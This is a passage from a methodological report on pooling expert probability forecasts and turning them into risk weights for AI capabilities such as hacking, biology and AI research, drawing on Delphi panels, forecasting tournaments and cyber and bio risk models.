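Forecasters extremise because most crowds are somewhere between these cases. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises two reasons from earlier work by Baron and colleagues. Each forecaster has only part of the evidence, and probabilities are pushed towards the middle of the scale because nobody can go below 0% or above 100%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) offers some mathematical support. In its model, when forecasters have different amounts of information, slightly extremising an average closely related to the geometric mean of odds is more likely to help than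 to hurt.

Extremising is much riskier for rare catastrophes because the usual formula moves the estimate away from 50%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) instead describes extremising as a move away from the marginal mean, the average expected before anyone has specific evidence. That average is 50% for a coin but close to zero for an epidemic, so the two versions can move the same epidemic estimate in opposite directions.

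Suppose two biologists both start from a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, and each then finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 1.5%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent whether or not an epidemic happens, Tammet and colleagues' formula for combining them is

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) ÷ π

where π is the shared starting probability. The answer is 7.2%. Extremising with γ = 1.5 would instead reduce 1.5% to 0.19%, which is below the starting point even though both biologists had found evidence of greater danger.

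That example also shows why multiplying odds would be a mistake for most AI risk panels, because it would count the same evidence many times. Panel members have usually read many of the same papers, and after a Delphi round they have also seen one another's reasons. If the panel consists of instances of one language model, they share nearly all their evidence.

Tammet and colleagues simulated repeated bets to measure how much a gambler loses by using the wrong rule. When the evidence was independent, a gambler who averaged the probabilities ended ten rounds with about half the wealth of one who knew the true probabilities. When the estimates described alternative cases, a gambler who multiplied odds lost almost as much. One who used the geometric mean of odds instead of the mean lost very little in that situation, but the simulation didn't cover rare events, for which the two rules differ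 most.

### Should a worried minority dominate?

Suppose one of ten experts puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and the other nine put it at 0.01%. The mean is 2%, and it would still be 2% if the other nine had answered zero. The geometric mean of odds is 0.02% and the median is 0.01%.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean. Expected harm rises in proportion to probability, so probabilities are the right scale for decisions. If each of the ten experts is equally likely to be right, there is a one in ten chance that the risk is 20%, which makes the overall risk about 2%. For someone deciding how much to spend on protection, the possibility that the worried expert is right matters far more than whether the other nine say 0.01% or 0.0001%.

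The essay also points out that log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so one unreliable source can move their average by any amount. If nine experts say 20% and one says one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds gives 3.5%, compared with 18% for the mean. If the tenth expert says zero, the geometric mean of odds gives zero. A minority can dominate either result, but when probabilities are small, the mean is most sensitive to the highest estimates and the geometric mean of odds to the lowest.

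One commenter on the essay objected, using a lottery as an example. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and one puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem an excellent buy. Another commenter replied with a case with the same numbers in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine base their estimate on the sequence's length and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten.

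No formula can distinguish these cases from the numbers alone, so organisers have to read the experts' reasons and ask about odd answers before pooling the estimates. In the malware pilot, for example, pooling the first answers would have included one expert's estimate of 75% for the easiest puzzle, which was probably the result of a misunderstanding.

The mean also depends heavily on who joins the panel. If an eleventh expert also said 20%, the mean would rise from 2% to 3.6%, while the median would stay at 0.01%. This is a serious problem for surveys of AI risk, since worried people may be more likely to volunteer. Trimming the highest and lowest of the ten original estimates isn't a neutral solution, because dropping the highest removes nearly all of the estimated risk and dropping the lowest removes almost none.

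The best argument for the geometric mean of odds is that extreme forecasts sometimes come from people who know more. Another commenter on the essay simulated experts who follow the same stream of news but stop at different times. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts. Averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. The argument is weaker for AI catastrophe, because someone who says 0.0001% may have better information or may give tiny probabilities to anything that has never happened.

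The geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In an example from the essay, exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Pooling the odds gives 32.5% for each event, or 97.5% in all. A builder who pooled experts' estimates of what share of the danger comes from hacking, biology and AI research would have the same problem. Rescaling the shares to add up to 100% fixes the total, but then the pooled figure for hacking depends on which other questions the organisers asked.

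### What tests of accuracy can show

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) proves that the Brier score of the mean forecast is never worse than the average of the individual Brier scores. The geometric mean of odds lacks this guarantee. If the catastrophe happens, the forecasts of 20% and 0.12% have an average Brier score of 0.82, where lower is better. Their mean scores 0.81, but their geometric mean of odds scores 0.97, which is worse than the average result of picking one of the two forecasters at random.

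Even so, the paper prefers averaging log-odds for its own forecasts on ForecastBench because it worked better in practice. Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* report that on the forecasting platform Metaculus, medians and averages of log-odds have consistently beaten averages of probabilities for yes-or-no questions. Tammet and colleagues cite tournament studies in which extremising improved scores further.

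Weights learned from past results can do better still. Peng and colleagues tested pairs of language models on ForecastBench in 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. In 11 groups, a weighted average of two weaker models matched or beat the strongest single model. Adding more models didn't consistently help. Peng and colleagues also describe a study by Douven in which formulas learned from data beat both the standard pooling rules and each of 15 language models. Nobody could learn such weights for AI catastrophe, because there are no past outcomes.

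Tests on rare events also favour low estimates until one of the events happens. When every estimate is below 50%, the geometric mean of odds is never higher than the arithmetic mean, so it scores at least as well each time the event doesn't happen. For the forecasts of 20% and 0.12%, the geometric mean has the better expected Brier score if the true probability is below 5.9%, halfway between the two pooled answers. The panel can't use this threshold to choose a method, because the true probability is what it is trying to estimate.

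### Sampling one expert at a time

Experts often give a range for each factor in a risk model instead of a single number. Whoever builds the model must either pool the experts' estimates of each factor and then calculate the harm, or calculate the harm separately for each expert and then pool the results. The two methods can give very different results, because an expert's estimates of different factors often come from one theory.

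Suppose one expert thinks AI mainly helps amateurs, and expects 1,000 successful attacks a year that each cause $100,000 in damage. Another thinks it mainly helps professionals, and expects 100 attacks that each cause $1 million. Both expect a total of $100 million a year. If the builder averages each factor before multiplying, the model has 550 attacks at $550,000 each, or $302.5 million, about three times what either expert expects.

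The error can also go the other way. Suppose one expert is pessimistic about both factors (1,000 attacks at $1 million) and the other is optimistic about both (100 attacks at $100,000). The averages of the factors are the same as before, so the model still gives $302.5 million. But the experts now expect $1 billion and $10 million, which average $505 million. The general formula is

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

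Averaging the factors first leaves out the covariance, which measures how much the experts' answers on the two factors rise and fall together. The covariance is −$202.5 million in the first case and +$202.5 million in the second.

Murray and colleagues avoid this error by taking all the factors in each simulation draw from one randomly chosen expert. In the first case above, every draw gives $100 million. If the simulation chose an expert separately for each factor, half the draws would use combinations that neither expert believes: a quarter would have 1,000 attacks at $1 million each, and another quarter would have 100 attacks at $100,000 each.

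This method gives every expert the same chance of being chosen, so it is a linear pool of whole distributions. A few very high estimates can dominate its mean. In the ransomware model, the mean harm from the human experts' answers was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results. A builder who used the simulation's median instead would get a lower weight for hacking.

The method preserves the links between one expert's answers but misses some links in the real world. For example, Murray and colleagues point out that more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, but their models don't include this connection. They also think the models probably underestimate the total if a few attacks could be enormous, and they recommend modelling those attacks separately.

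A builder could pool the distributions geometrically instead. Suppose one analyst sees a safeguard fail in 12 of 20 attempts and another sees it fail in 18 of 20. Tammet and colleagues show that if both analysts started with no view about the failure rate, the geometric pool of their conclusions is what one analyst would believe after seeing 15 failures in 20. The linear pool keeps both conclusions as separate possibilities. According to *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), linear pooling tends to preserve disagreement, while logarithmic (geometric) pooling emphasises what the forecasters agree on.

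### When to report two sets of weights

The malware pilot's mean of 58% falls in the wide gap between the two groups' answers. Murray and colleagues found that the groups disagreed about whether hacking puzzles resemble real criminal work. The chance of success is about 72% if Group A is right and 38% if Group B is right. Nobody on the panel believed the pooled figure, but it is useful for calculating expected harm.

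Pooling can also hide that two theories rank AI systems in opposite orders. Suppose a builder judges that a comparable improvement in AI research adds as much danger as 30 points of malware uplift. Group A's average uplift of 47 points then gives hacking a weight of 0.61, and Group B's 13 points give it a weight of 0.30. The two example systems at the start of this report switch order at a hacking weight of 0.4, so the better hacker ranks as more dangerous under Group A's weights and the better researcher does under Group B's. The pooled weight of 0.53 puts the better hacker first without showing that the ranking depends on which theory is right.

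In a case like this, the builder should report both sets of weights and the theory behind each. If a regulator needs a single number, the builder can average the two theories' estimates, weighting each by how likely its theory is to be true. Averaging over the five experts gave Group A's theory 60% of the weight only because three of them were in Group A. Treating the theories as equally likely would reduce the pooled estimate from 58.2% to 54.8%.

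Reporting two sets, however, lets a company quote whichever one makes its system look safer. The number of sets can also grow quickly, since two camps on each of three capabilities could produce eight combinations. Keeping each expert's answers together limits these to combinations that someone on the panel holds.

Some camps also arise from how the organisers ran the study. The pilot's two groups discussed each puzzle separately, which may have driven them further apart. In the 2023 project, the most worried sceptic (2%) and the least worried member of the concerned group (2.4%) nearly agreed, but dividing the experts into two camps would separate them. Using two sets of weights is most justified when there is a clear gap between the two sides' estimates and each side gives a different reason for its answers.

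## Turning pooled estimates into weights

A risk weight has to express how much danger one more point of a capability adds, compared with one more point of another. Pooled estimates don't yet do this, even if everyone accepts the pooling rule. Decision analysts, who study choices with several criteria, have developed ways to ask people for such weights directly. A builder can also calculate them from estimates of harm.

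No published study appears to have asked a panel directly for weights on AI capabilities. The closest is *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI* (2025), in which 38 academics and four AI chatbots compared six challenges that AI poses to society, such as economic disruption and regulation. Both groups gave the most weight to data privacy and security and the least to social and cultural resistance. None of the six challenges is an AI capability, and the list came partly from ChatGPT, one of the four chatbots that then judged it.

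Some builders choose the weights themselves. *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025) scores language models on their answers to dangerous requests, with example weights of 1.2 for an uncertain answer, 2.7 for partial instructions and 5.0 for full ones. The weights come from pilot testing, and the paper argues that any weights in the right order would still allow a meaningful comparison. But changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two models even if the weights stay in the same order. Suppose that in 100 requests, one model gives full instructions 10 times and another gives partial instructions 20 times. Their weighted totals are 50 and 54, but if partial instructions had a weight of 2.0, the totals would be 50 and 40.

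### Why "how important is cyber?" isn't enough

One expert may answer this question by comparing a system that can't hack at all with one that can shut down a power grid, while another may compare this year's best model with last year's. They could agree about every fact and still give very different answers because they have different ranges of capability in mind.

A capability's weight also depends on the range of scores being compared. Suppose systems score between 40 and 80 on a hacking test, and the builder rescales the scores so that 40 becomes 0 and 80 becomes 1. The weight on hacking then represents the harm added by all 40 points. If the builder next rescales a group that scores only between 60 and 80, and each point adds the same harm as before, the weight on hacking should halve relative to the other weights, because keeping the old one would make each point count double.

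People often fail to make this adjustment. In two experiments reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) found that weights didn't respond to the range when people rated importance directly. Weights responded more under two methods in which people judged specific changes, but still less than they should have. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also reports that weights adjusted too little under both methods it tested.

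The organisers of an AI panel could run a similar check by asking for weights, halving the range for hacking and asking again. Experts whose weights stay the same are probably rating how serious cyberattacks seem in general.

### Four ways to ask for a weight

In direct rating, each expert scores every capability separately, for example from 0 to 10. Dividing each score by the total turns scores of 8 for biology, 6 for hacking and 4 for persuasion into weights of 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. If experts instead divide 100 points among the capabilities, they must take points from one to give more to another. Both methods are quick, but experts can complete them without thinking about ranges.

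In the 272-expert Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues took a rough vote on importance by asking all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks received votes from 26.8% of the experts and dangerous capabilities from 21.6%, although the panel gave the two almost the same chance of causing catastrophe. Overreliance on AI came eighth in the vote but 20th by mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may come to mind more easily outside an expert's own field, or that the experts cared about things the severity scale missed. Weights based on these votes would reflect those influences too.

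Pairwise comparison breaks the task into smaller questions. In the analytic hierarchy process, which Saaty set out in 1980, experts state how many times more important one item is than another, on a scale from 1 to 9. In the version of the scale in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026), 3 means a slight preference and 5 a clear one. The answers form a matrix A, and the weights w are the solution of

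A·w = λ·w

with the largest possible λ, rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose an expert rates biology as three times as important as hacking and hacking as twice as important as persuasion. To be consistent, the expert should rate biology as six times as important as persuasion, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. If the expert says "twice" instead, the weights become 0.55, 0.26 and 0.19. The method measures such contradictions with the consistency ratio:

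CR = (λ − n) ÷ ((n − 1) × R)

Here n is the number of items and R is the average value of (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1) for random answers, which is about 0.58 for three items. The inconsistent answers give a λ of 3.14 and a ratio of about 0.12. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) uses the usual limit of 0.10, so this expert would have to reconsider their answers.

A consistent expert can still have the wrong range in mind. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* reports an experiment in which weights from the analytic hierarchy process varied significantly less with the range than weights from methods that ask about specific changes. The process's 9-point scale is also too short for some risks. By the median superforecaster estimates in the 2022 tournament, AI was 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, and no single answer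 on the scale can express that. Combining experts' answers can also hide disagreement. According to *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026), the analytic hierarchy process takes the geometric mean of the experts' answers to each comparison. If one expert calls biology nine times as important as hacking and another says the reverse, the pooled answer is that they are equally important.

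Swing weighting asks experts to compare improvements over a stated range on each measure. The organisers describe a system at the bottom of every range, perhaps one that scores 40 on hacking and 30 on persuasion and enables 5% of novices to complete a set of laboratory tasks. Then they ask whether danger would increase most if hacking rose to 80, persuasion to 70 or novice success to 25%. An expert who chooses novice success gives that improvement 100 points and rates the others against it, say 60 for hacking and 40 for persuasion. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for novice success, 0.3 for hacking and 0.2 for persuasion.

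Each weight applies to a whole swing. Hacking's weight of 0.3 covers a swing of 40 points, or 0.0075 per point, while biology's weight of 0.5 covers a swing of 20 percentage points, or 0.025 per percentage point. So one percentage point of novice success in biology counts as much as about 3.3 points in hacking.

The organisers can check this with a trade-off question, asking the expert how many points of hacking would be as dangerous as a six-point rise in novice success. The expert's earlier answers imply 20. The two methods may disagree, since Fischer found that trade-off questions gave the most important item more weight than swing weighting did. If the gap is large, the organisers will at least know which answers to discuss with the expert.

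Swing weighting is the best of the four for a panel on AI capabilities, because its answers have a definite meaning. Its weakness is that experts have to judge "danger" as a whole, which combines the chance of an attack, its size and how bad it would be. Two experts may give different weights because they disagree about whether a cheap attack is likely, or because they value lives and money differently, and readers can't tell which from the weights alone.

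### Calculating weights from estimates of harm

A builder who has estimates of harm at two levels of capability can calculate the weight before rescaling:

weight = (harm at the higher level − harm at the lower level) ÷ (higher score − lower score)

The biology surveys contain almost enough information to calculate a weight. In Parry and colleagues' forecasts, each extra percentage point of novice success in the laboratory adds about 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk of an outbreak. The bioterrorism report implies 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so each extra point of novice success adds about 280 expected deaths a year, or $2.3 billion a year at a little over $8 million per life.

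If another panel estimated that a point of hacking adds $800 million a year, the weights would be 0.74 for biology and 0.26 for hacking. But if the average epidemic killed only 100,000 people, a point of novice success would add about $170 million, and biology's weight would fall to 0.17. Calculated weights are no more certain than the estimates behind them. But a critic can find the assumption about deaths and change it, which isn't possible when an expert gives biology 74 points out of 100.

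The builder also has to choose whether to pool the estimates before or after converting them into shares. Suppose one expert estimates that an improvement in hacking adds 20 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and an improvement in biology adds 10, while another expert estimates 0.1 and 0.4. Averaging first gives 10.05 and 5.2, so hacking gets 66% of the weight. Converting first gives hacking 67% from the first expert and 20% from the second, an average of 43%, so biology gets the larger share, 57%.

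When the Forecasting Research Institute reported AI's share of all catastrophic risk, it calculated the share from each forecaster's estimates and then took the median. This gives every forecaster an equal say about relative size, however worried they are. For a score meant to track expected harm, it makes more sense to average the experts' estimates before converting them to shares, because converting first discards their estimates of how large the harm is.

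### A worked example with the 272 experts' ratings

The simplest way to get weights from an existing study is to divide each risk's rating by the total. These are the results for the five risks that the 272 experts rated most severe:

| Risk | Mean severity | Weight from severity | Chance of catastrophe | Weight from catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 20.1% | 21.5% | 23.9% |
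| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 20.1% | 16.6% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 20.1% | 21.0% | 23.4% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 20.0% | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 19.8% | 12.8% | 14.2% |

The severity ratings lead to almost equal weights, so a builder who used them would have gained very little from asking 272 people.

Neither column of weights shows how much harm each extra unit of capability adds, because the experts rated total risk. Competitive dynamics and power centralisation, which no test of a model measures, also account for 38.5% of the catastrophe-based weight.

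Suppose the experts had also said that 20 more points on a hacking test would raise the chance of a catastrophe caused by weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 22%, and that 20 more points on a persuasion test would raise the chance of one caused by false information from 12.8% to 16.8%. Each point of persuasion would then add four times as much risk as a point of hacking, even though false information has the lower total risk. The published figures are compatible with this result and with the opposite one.

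### Capabilities that multiply each other

Even correct weights can give the wrong answer if the danger isn't a sum of each capability's separate contribution. Suppose a biological attack succeeds only if both the planning and the laboratory work succeed, and the two are independent. With one AI system, planning has a 90% chance of success and the laboratory work has a 10% chance. With another system, both have a 50% chance. A weighted sum with equal weights rates the two systems the same, but the attack has a 9% chance of success with the first and 25% with the second.

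Taking logarithms solves this for a single kind of attack, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. It doesn't work for the whole index, because the harms from cyberattacks and biological attacks add rather than multiply. A more accurate index would multiply the factors within each kind of attack and then add the results.

A builder could instead keep the weighted sum and add a weight for each pair of capabilities, to cover the extra danger when a system has both. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten with five capabilities to 45 with ten. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes this problem for risk models in general. According to the paper, most current risk models avoid it by assuming that the factors are independent, although an AI model that is good at creating malware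 is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

### Dividing a product with Shapley values

When several factors multiply, the share of the increase credited to each one depends on the order in which they change. The ransomware model starts with about $102 million in yearly damage. Suppose AI triples the number of criminal groups, doubles their attempts, and multiplies the chance of success by 1.5 and the damage per attack by 1.2. The total rises 10.8-fold, to $1.1 billion. Tripling the number of groups adds $204 million if that change is applied first and $734 million if it is applied last.

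Shapley values, a method from game theory, remove this dependence by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues applied the method to the logarithm of total harm. A factor's contribution is then the same in every order, and the formula reduces to

share of factor i = 100 × ln(gᵢ) ÷ (|ln(g₁)| + |ln(g₂)| + … + |ln(gₙ)|)

where g is the number by which AI multiplies the factor. In the example, the number of groups gets 46%, attempts 29%, the chance of success 17% and damage 8%.

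A factor that falls gets a negative share. If AI multiplied one factor by four and halved another, their shares would be 67% and −33%.

No factor was clearly the main cause of the change in harm across the nine kinds of attack. A factor that was crucial in one could be irrelevant or even negative in another. The number of attempts per group was never the largest contributor. The reason given by the simulated experts, which supplied most of the estimates, was that more attempts would attract the police and require more infrastructure. When Murray and colleagues divided the chance of success among the steps of an attack, five steps, including getting into the network and moving between its computers, had more influence than the rest, though their importance also varied by kind of attack.

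This is evidence against giving hacking one fixed weight, since the effect of the same skill depends on the attack. The estimates deserve caution, though, because the simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which produced some of the negative shares.

The shares aren't risk weights either, because they divide the increase among factors such as the number of criminals, not among capabilities such as hacking and persuasion. They also describe a change from one level of AI to another. If AI hasn't affected the damage per attack, that factor's share is zero, even though doubling it would still double the total.

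A builder could apply the method to capabilities by asking experts to estimate the harm with each combination of improvements. Three capabilities would need eight estimates, which is manageable, but ten would need 1,024.

### Harm counted twice

A weighted sum also counts an event twice when two categories cover it. "Dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" together get 47% of the weight from catastrophe in the table above. If 10 percentage points of each estimate refer to the same disasters, such as an attack with an AI-designed virus, counting those disasters once reduces the pair's combined weight to 41% and raises the weight of every other risk.

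Murray and colleagues faced similar overlaps between the steps of a cyberattack. Hackers have to avoid detection throughout, so experts who estimate the chance of stealing data may already account for the chance of being detected. In those cases, the researchers left out the separate step of evading defences or assumed that it always succeeded. They treated failed preparation as a reduction in the number of attempts, because the attack never begins.

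The organisers of a panel on AI capabilities could assign each kind of harm to a single category before the experts see the questions. They could also ask for the total expected harm and compare it with the sum of the estimates for each category. If the sum is much larger than the total, the experts have probably counted something twice. This test doesn't work with probabilities of catastrophe, because more than one catastrophe can happen, so the separate probabilities can correctly add up to more than the probability of at least one.

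### Sudden jumps in danger

A single weight assumes that every benchmark point adds the same harm. In Murray and colleagues' model of attacks on large infrastructure, the simulated experts thought that the AI of late 2025 gave little help with sophisticated exploits, but they expected much more help from a system that could solve every task in the benchmark. If they are right, harm would rise slowly at first, then quickly once AI could handle sophisticated exploits.

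Suppose each point of hacking adds $100 million a year up to a score of 60, and $2 billion after that. An average weight would exaggerate the danger from progress at low scores and greatly understate it just above 60. The builder can avoid this by replacing each weighted score with a curve that gives the expected harm at each level, and adding up the curves:

S = H₁(c₁) + H₂(c₂) + … + Hₙ(cₙ)

The weight of a capability is then the slope of its curve at the system's present score. This method suits the surveys that ask about several levels of capability. However, the resulting weights are harder to explain than a single fixed list, and experts have to agree roughly on where the curve jumps.

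### Whether AI research should include indirect effects

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists AI research and development as a potentially dangerous capability, along with cyber skills and knowledge of biological weapons. But a system that is good at AI research harms few people directly. Most of the danger comes from the systems it helps to build, which may be better at hacking or biology. The organizers therefore have to tell the panel whether to count these indirect effects.

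If it shouldn't, the weight on AI research will be close to zero. If it should, the formula is

weight of AI research = direct harm + (weight of hacking × gain in hacking) + (weight of biology × gain in biology) + …

where each gain is what one more point of AI research skill leads to within a stated time. Suppose one point leads to another 0.8 points of hacking and 0.3 points of novice success within a year. With the earlier values of $800 million and $2.3 billion, the indirect harm is about $1.3 billion. This settles the comparison between the two systems at the start of this report. If indirect effects don't count, the better hacker is more dangerous. If they do, hacking's weight relative to AI research is 0.38, just below the 0.4 at which the ranking reverses, and the better researcher is more dangerous.

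Counting indirect effects can lead to double counting over time. This year's score for the research system would include hacking skills that its successor will have next year, and the successor's score would include them again. That is fine if each score is a separate forecast of where a system could lead, but nobody should add the scores. A builder could also publish separate scores for the harm a system could do now and for how much it speeds up AI progress.

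Faster research adds some danger whatever capabilities it produces, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Both optimists and pessimists made this point in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on catastrophic risk. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 eight percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. If a system's research skill raised the chance of the rapid scenario from 20% to 30%, and lowered the chance of the slow one equally, it would add about 0.8 points to the risk. This estimate assumes that the speed of progress causes the whole difference between the scenarios. It also already includes harm from better hacking and biology, so adding it to the indirect harm in the formula would count that part twice.

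### Separate thresholds instead of one score

A regulator or company can avoid weights by setting a limit for each capability and acting when a system crosses any limit. Biologists can then set the limit for biology without comparing it with hacking, and a low score in one area can't make up for a dangerous score in another.

Many AI companies already work this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework with one threshold for enabling someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, and another for automating powerful cyberattacks that could cause critical damage. The review gives the framework a score of only 10% for stating its thresholds in numbers. Jackson and colleagues similarly object that terms such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently.

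Setting a numerical limit can still require a judgment about weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) proposes a limit of 55% for hazardous biological knowledge and reports that most of the models tested exceeded it. The limit combines experts' performance on a knowledge test, a target for predicting toxicity, and the rate at which a model should refuse harmful requests, so someone had to decide how much each of these counts.

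Separate thresholds also make systems harder to compare. If one system crosses the threshold for hacking and another crosses the threshold for biology, the thresholds don't show which is more dangerous. A system just below every threshold could be worse than either, because attackers can combine its skills. Murray and colleagues add that capability thresholds don't measure risk, so a company can't use them to show that its safeguards have reduced the danger enough.

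Thresholds can contain an exchange rate too. If we count only deaths, the limits in California's SB 53 (50 people or $1 billion in damage) equate each death with $20 million. That rate functions as a weight, whether or not lawmakers call it one.

Regulators can keep separate limits and still measure risk by setting the limits in terms of harm. Murray and colleagues give the example of American aviation rules, which limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. An AI regulator could set a maximum expected harm for each kind of attack and leave developers to show that their systems stay below it.

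This needs the same uncertain estimates as a risk weight, and mistakes in them can be more serious. Jackson and colleagues warn that models covering only some of the ways AI could cause harm may underestimate the total. An underestimate can still help a company decide which safeguard to build first, but it could lead a regulator to approve a system that is over the limit. Jackson and colleagues recommend using different models for different decisions. A regulator could use cautious limits for each capability to decide which systems companies may release, and a weighted score to decide which of those to monitor most closely.

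## Whether the results are stable

A regulator who uses a weighted score to decide which systems to monitor needs weights that would change little if someone repeated the study. A repeat could use the same experts at a later date, different experts, different wording, a different assumption about the world, or more capable AI systems. Researchers have some evidence about each of these changes, but most of it concerns total risk or AI's general impact. No study appears to have asked a panel directly for weights on AI capabilities, so nobody has tested whether such weights are stable.

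Unstable estimates don't always produce unstable weights, which change only when some estimates move by a larger factor than others.

### The same experts nine months later

In spring 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel again asked its members how much AI will have changed society by 2040, a question from its first survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two sets of answers. Panellists gave a probability to each level of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10.

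Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. But one point is a large change on this scale, the whole distance from credit cards to electricity, so someone could move that far and still count among the 74%.

The averages also understate how much individuals moved, because many of the changes cancelled out. The experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 26% of the combined group moved by more than a point, so the average size of a member's change, up or down, must have been more than 0.26 points.

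The most common answer changed more visibly. In the first survey, the largest group of superforecasters (38%) thought "technology of the decade" was most likely. In the second, the largest group (43%) thought "technology of the century" was. Among experts, the share who thought "century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Very small revisions can produce a change like this. Someone who gives 36% to the decade and 34% to the century can change their top answer by moving two percentage points from one to the other, which raises their average level by only 0.02.

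The comparison leaves out everyone who missed either survey, roughly a third of the original panel of 339 experts and about 60 superforecasters. If people who had changed their minds were more or less likely to keep answering, the 74% figure would be wrong for the whole panel.

The question also covers benefits, so someone might move AI from level 8 to level 9 because they expect it to cure more diseases, without changing their estimate of catastrophic risk. For catastrophe, the best evidence comes from two smaller studies. The biosecurity forecasters lowered their median by a third after learning the result of the laboratory trial. In the 2023 project on AI extinction risk, neither side changed its estimates much after eight weeks of argument. A builder who took weights from only one side would have got similar results before and after the project, but very different results using the other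 side's weights.

A steady answer is not always a good sign either. AI systems improved a great deal between the monthly panel's two surveys, so someone who gave the same answer both times may have been right all along or may have ignored those improvements.

### When estimates move closer together

Experts can also change their answers within a single study. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the spread of the human answers in the ransomware study fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between the two rounds. The spread in their panel of Claude Opus 4.1 instances fell much further, from 0.49 to 0.19.

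Answers can converge because people learn something or because they don't want to stand out. Suppose three experts estimate a risk at 10%, 20% and 60%. If each moves a quarter of the way towards the average of 30%, their new answers are 15%, 22.5% and 52.5%. The spread is a quarter smaller, but the average is still 30%. Suppose instead that the expert at 60% shows the other two a test result they hadn't seen, and they raise their estimates to 40% and 45%. The answers are again closer together, but the average has risen to about 48%.

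If the spread falls between rounds while the average stays the same, the experts may only have moved towards one another, so a builder should keep the wider first-round range as the measure of uncertainty. A shift in the average suggests that an argument persuaded someone, but it doesn't prove the argument was right, because a confident expert with bad evidence can also move a panel.

RAND's experiment with almanac questions included a control group that received no feedback, and its answers converged about as much as those of the group that did. Some of the convergence in AI risk panels may therefore come from thinking about the question again. Everyone in the ransomware panel took part in the discussion, so we can't tell from that study how much of the convergence came from rethinking.

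Organisers could divide a panel into three groups. One would see only the other experts' numbers, another would see only their reasons, and the third would see neither. If the numbers group converged as much as the reasons group, conformity would be a more likely explanation than persuasion. Organisers could also include a few seed questions with known answers to check whether the revisions brought people closer to the truth.

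Written reasons are much weaker evidence. The human explanations in the ransomware study averaged 234 characters, or about 40 words. Lorenz and Fritz found that the language models mentioned the panel's average in their explanations more often than the humans did. The humans also moved towards the average, but didn't write that down. A reader who saw only their reasons could conclude that the panel hadn't influenced them.

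Some comments in the 272-expert Delphi study do look like learning. One expert raised a rating of how responsible governments and regulators are for unequal performance between groups, explaining that only they can set and enforce binding standards. Others held out against the majority, including one who wrote that the prevailing view of who is responsible for security flaws "doesn't reflect reality", because the flaws are in the systems that companies build around a model. But Saeri and colleagues chose the published comments partly for their clarity, and these examples concern responsibility, so we can't tell from them how often experts revised a severity rating for a good reason.

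Saeri and colleagues considered judging consensus by whether the experts' answers were stable between rounds, but instead measured agreement in the final answers because they thought readers would understand it more easily. Experts who answer 5%, 20% and 50% in every round would pass only the stability test, while experts who all move from 10% to 30% would pass only the agreement test. For a risk weight, the second panel should worry a builder more, because another round might have changed its answers again. Others can compare the rounds using the study's public data, but the questionnaire's pre-filled answers would make the ratings look more stable than the experts' opinions were.

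### Another panel

Separate panels have given different answers to nearly the same question about AI catastrophe. In 2022, the tournament's AI specialists put the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%. In 2026, the experts on the monthly panel put it at 5%. The later estimate is lower even though AI became far more capable in those four years. The most likely explanation is that the panels had different members, since the monthly panel draws on a wider range of professions.

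In biology, two panels gave the same median for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, one before a model matched the top virologists and one after. But the first panel had expected such a model to raise the risk fivefold, so the panels disagree about what the model's ability implies.

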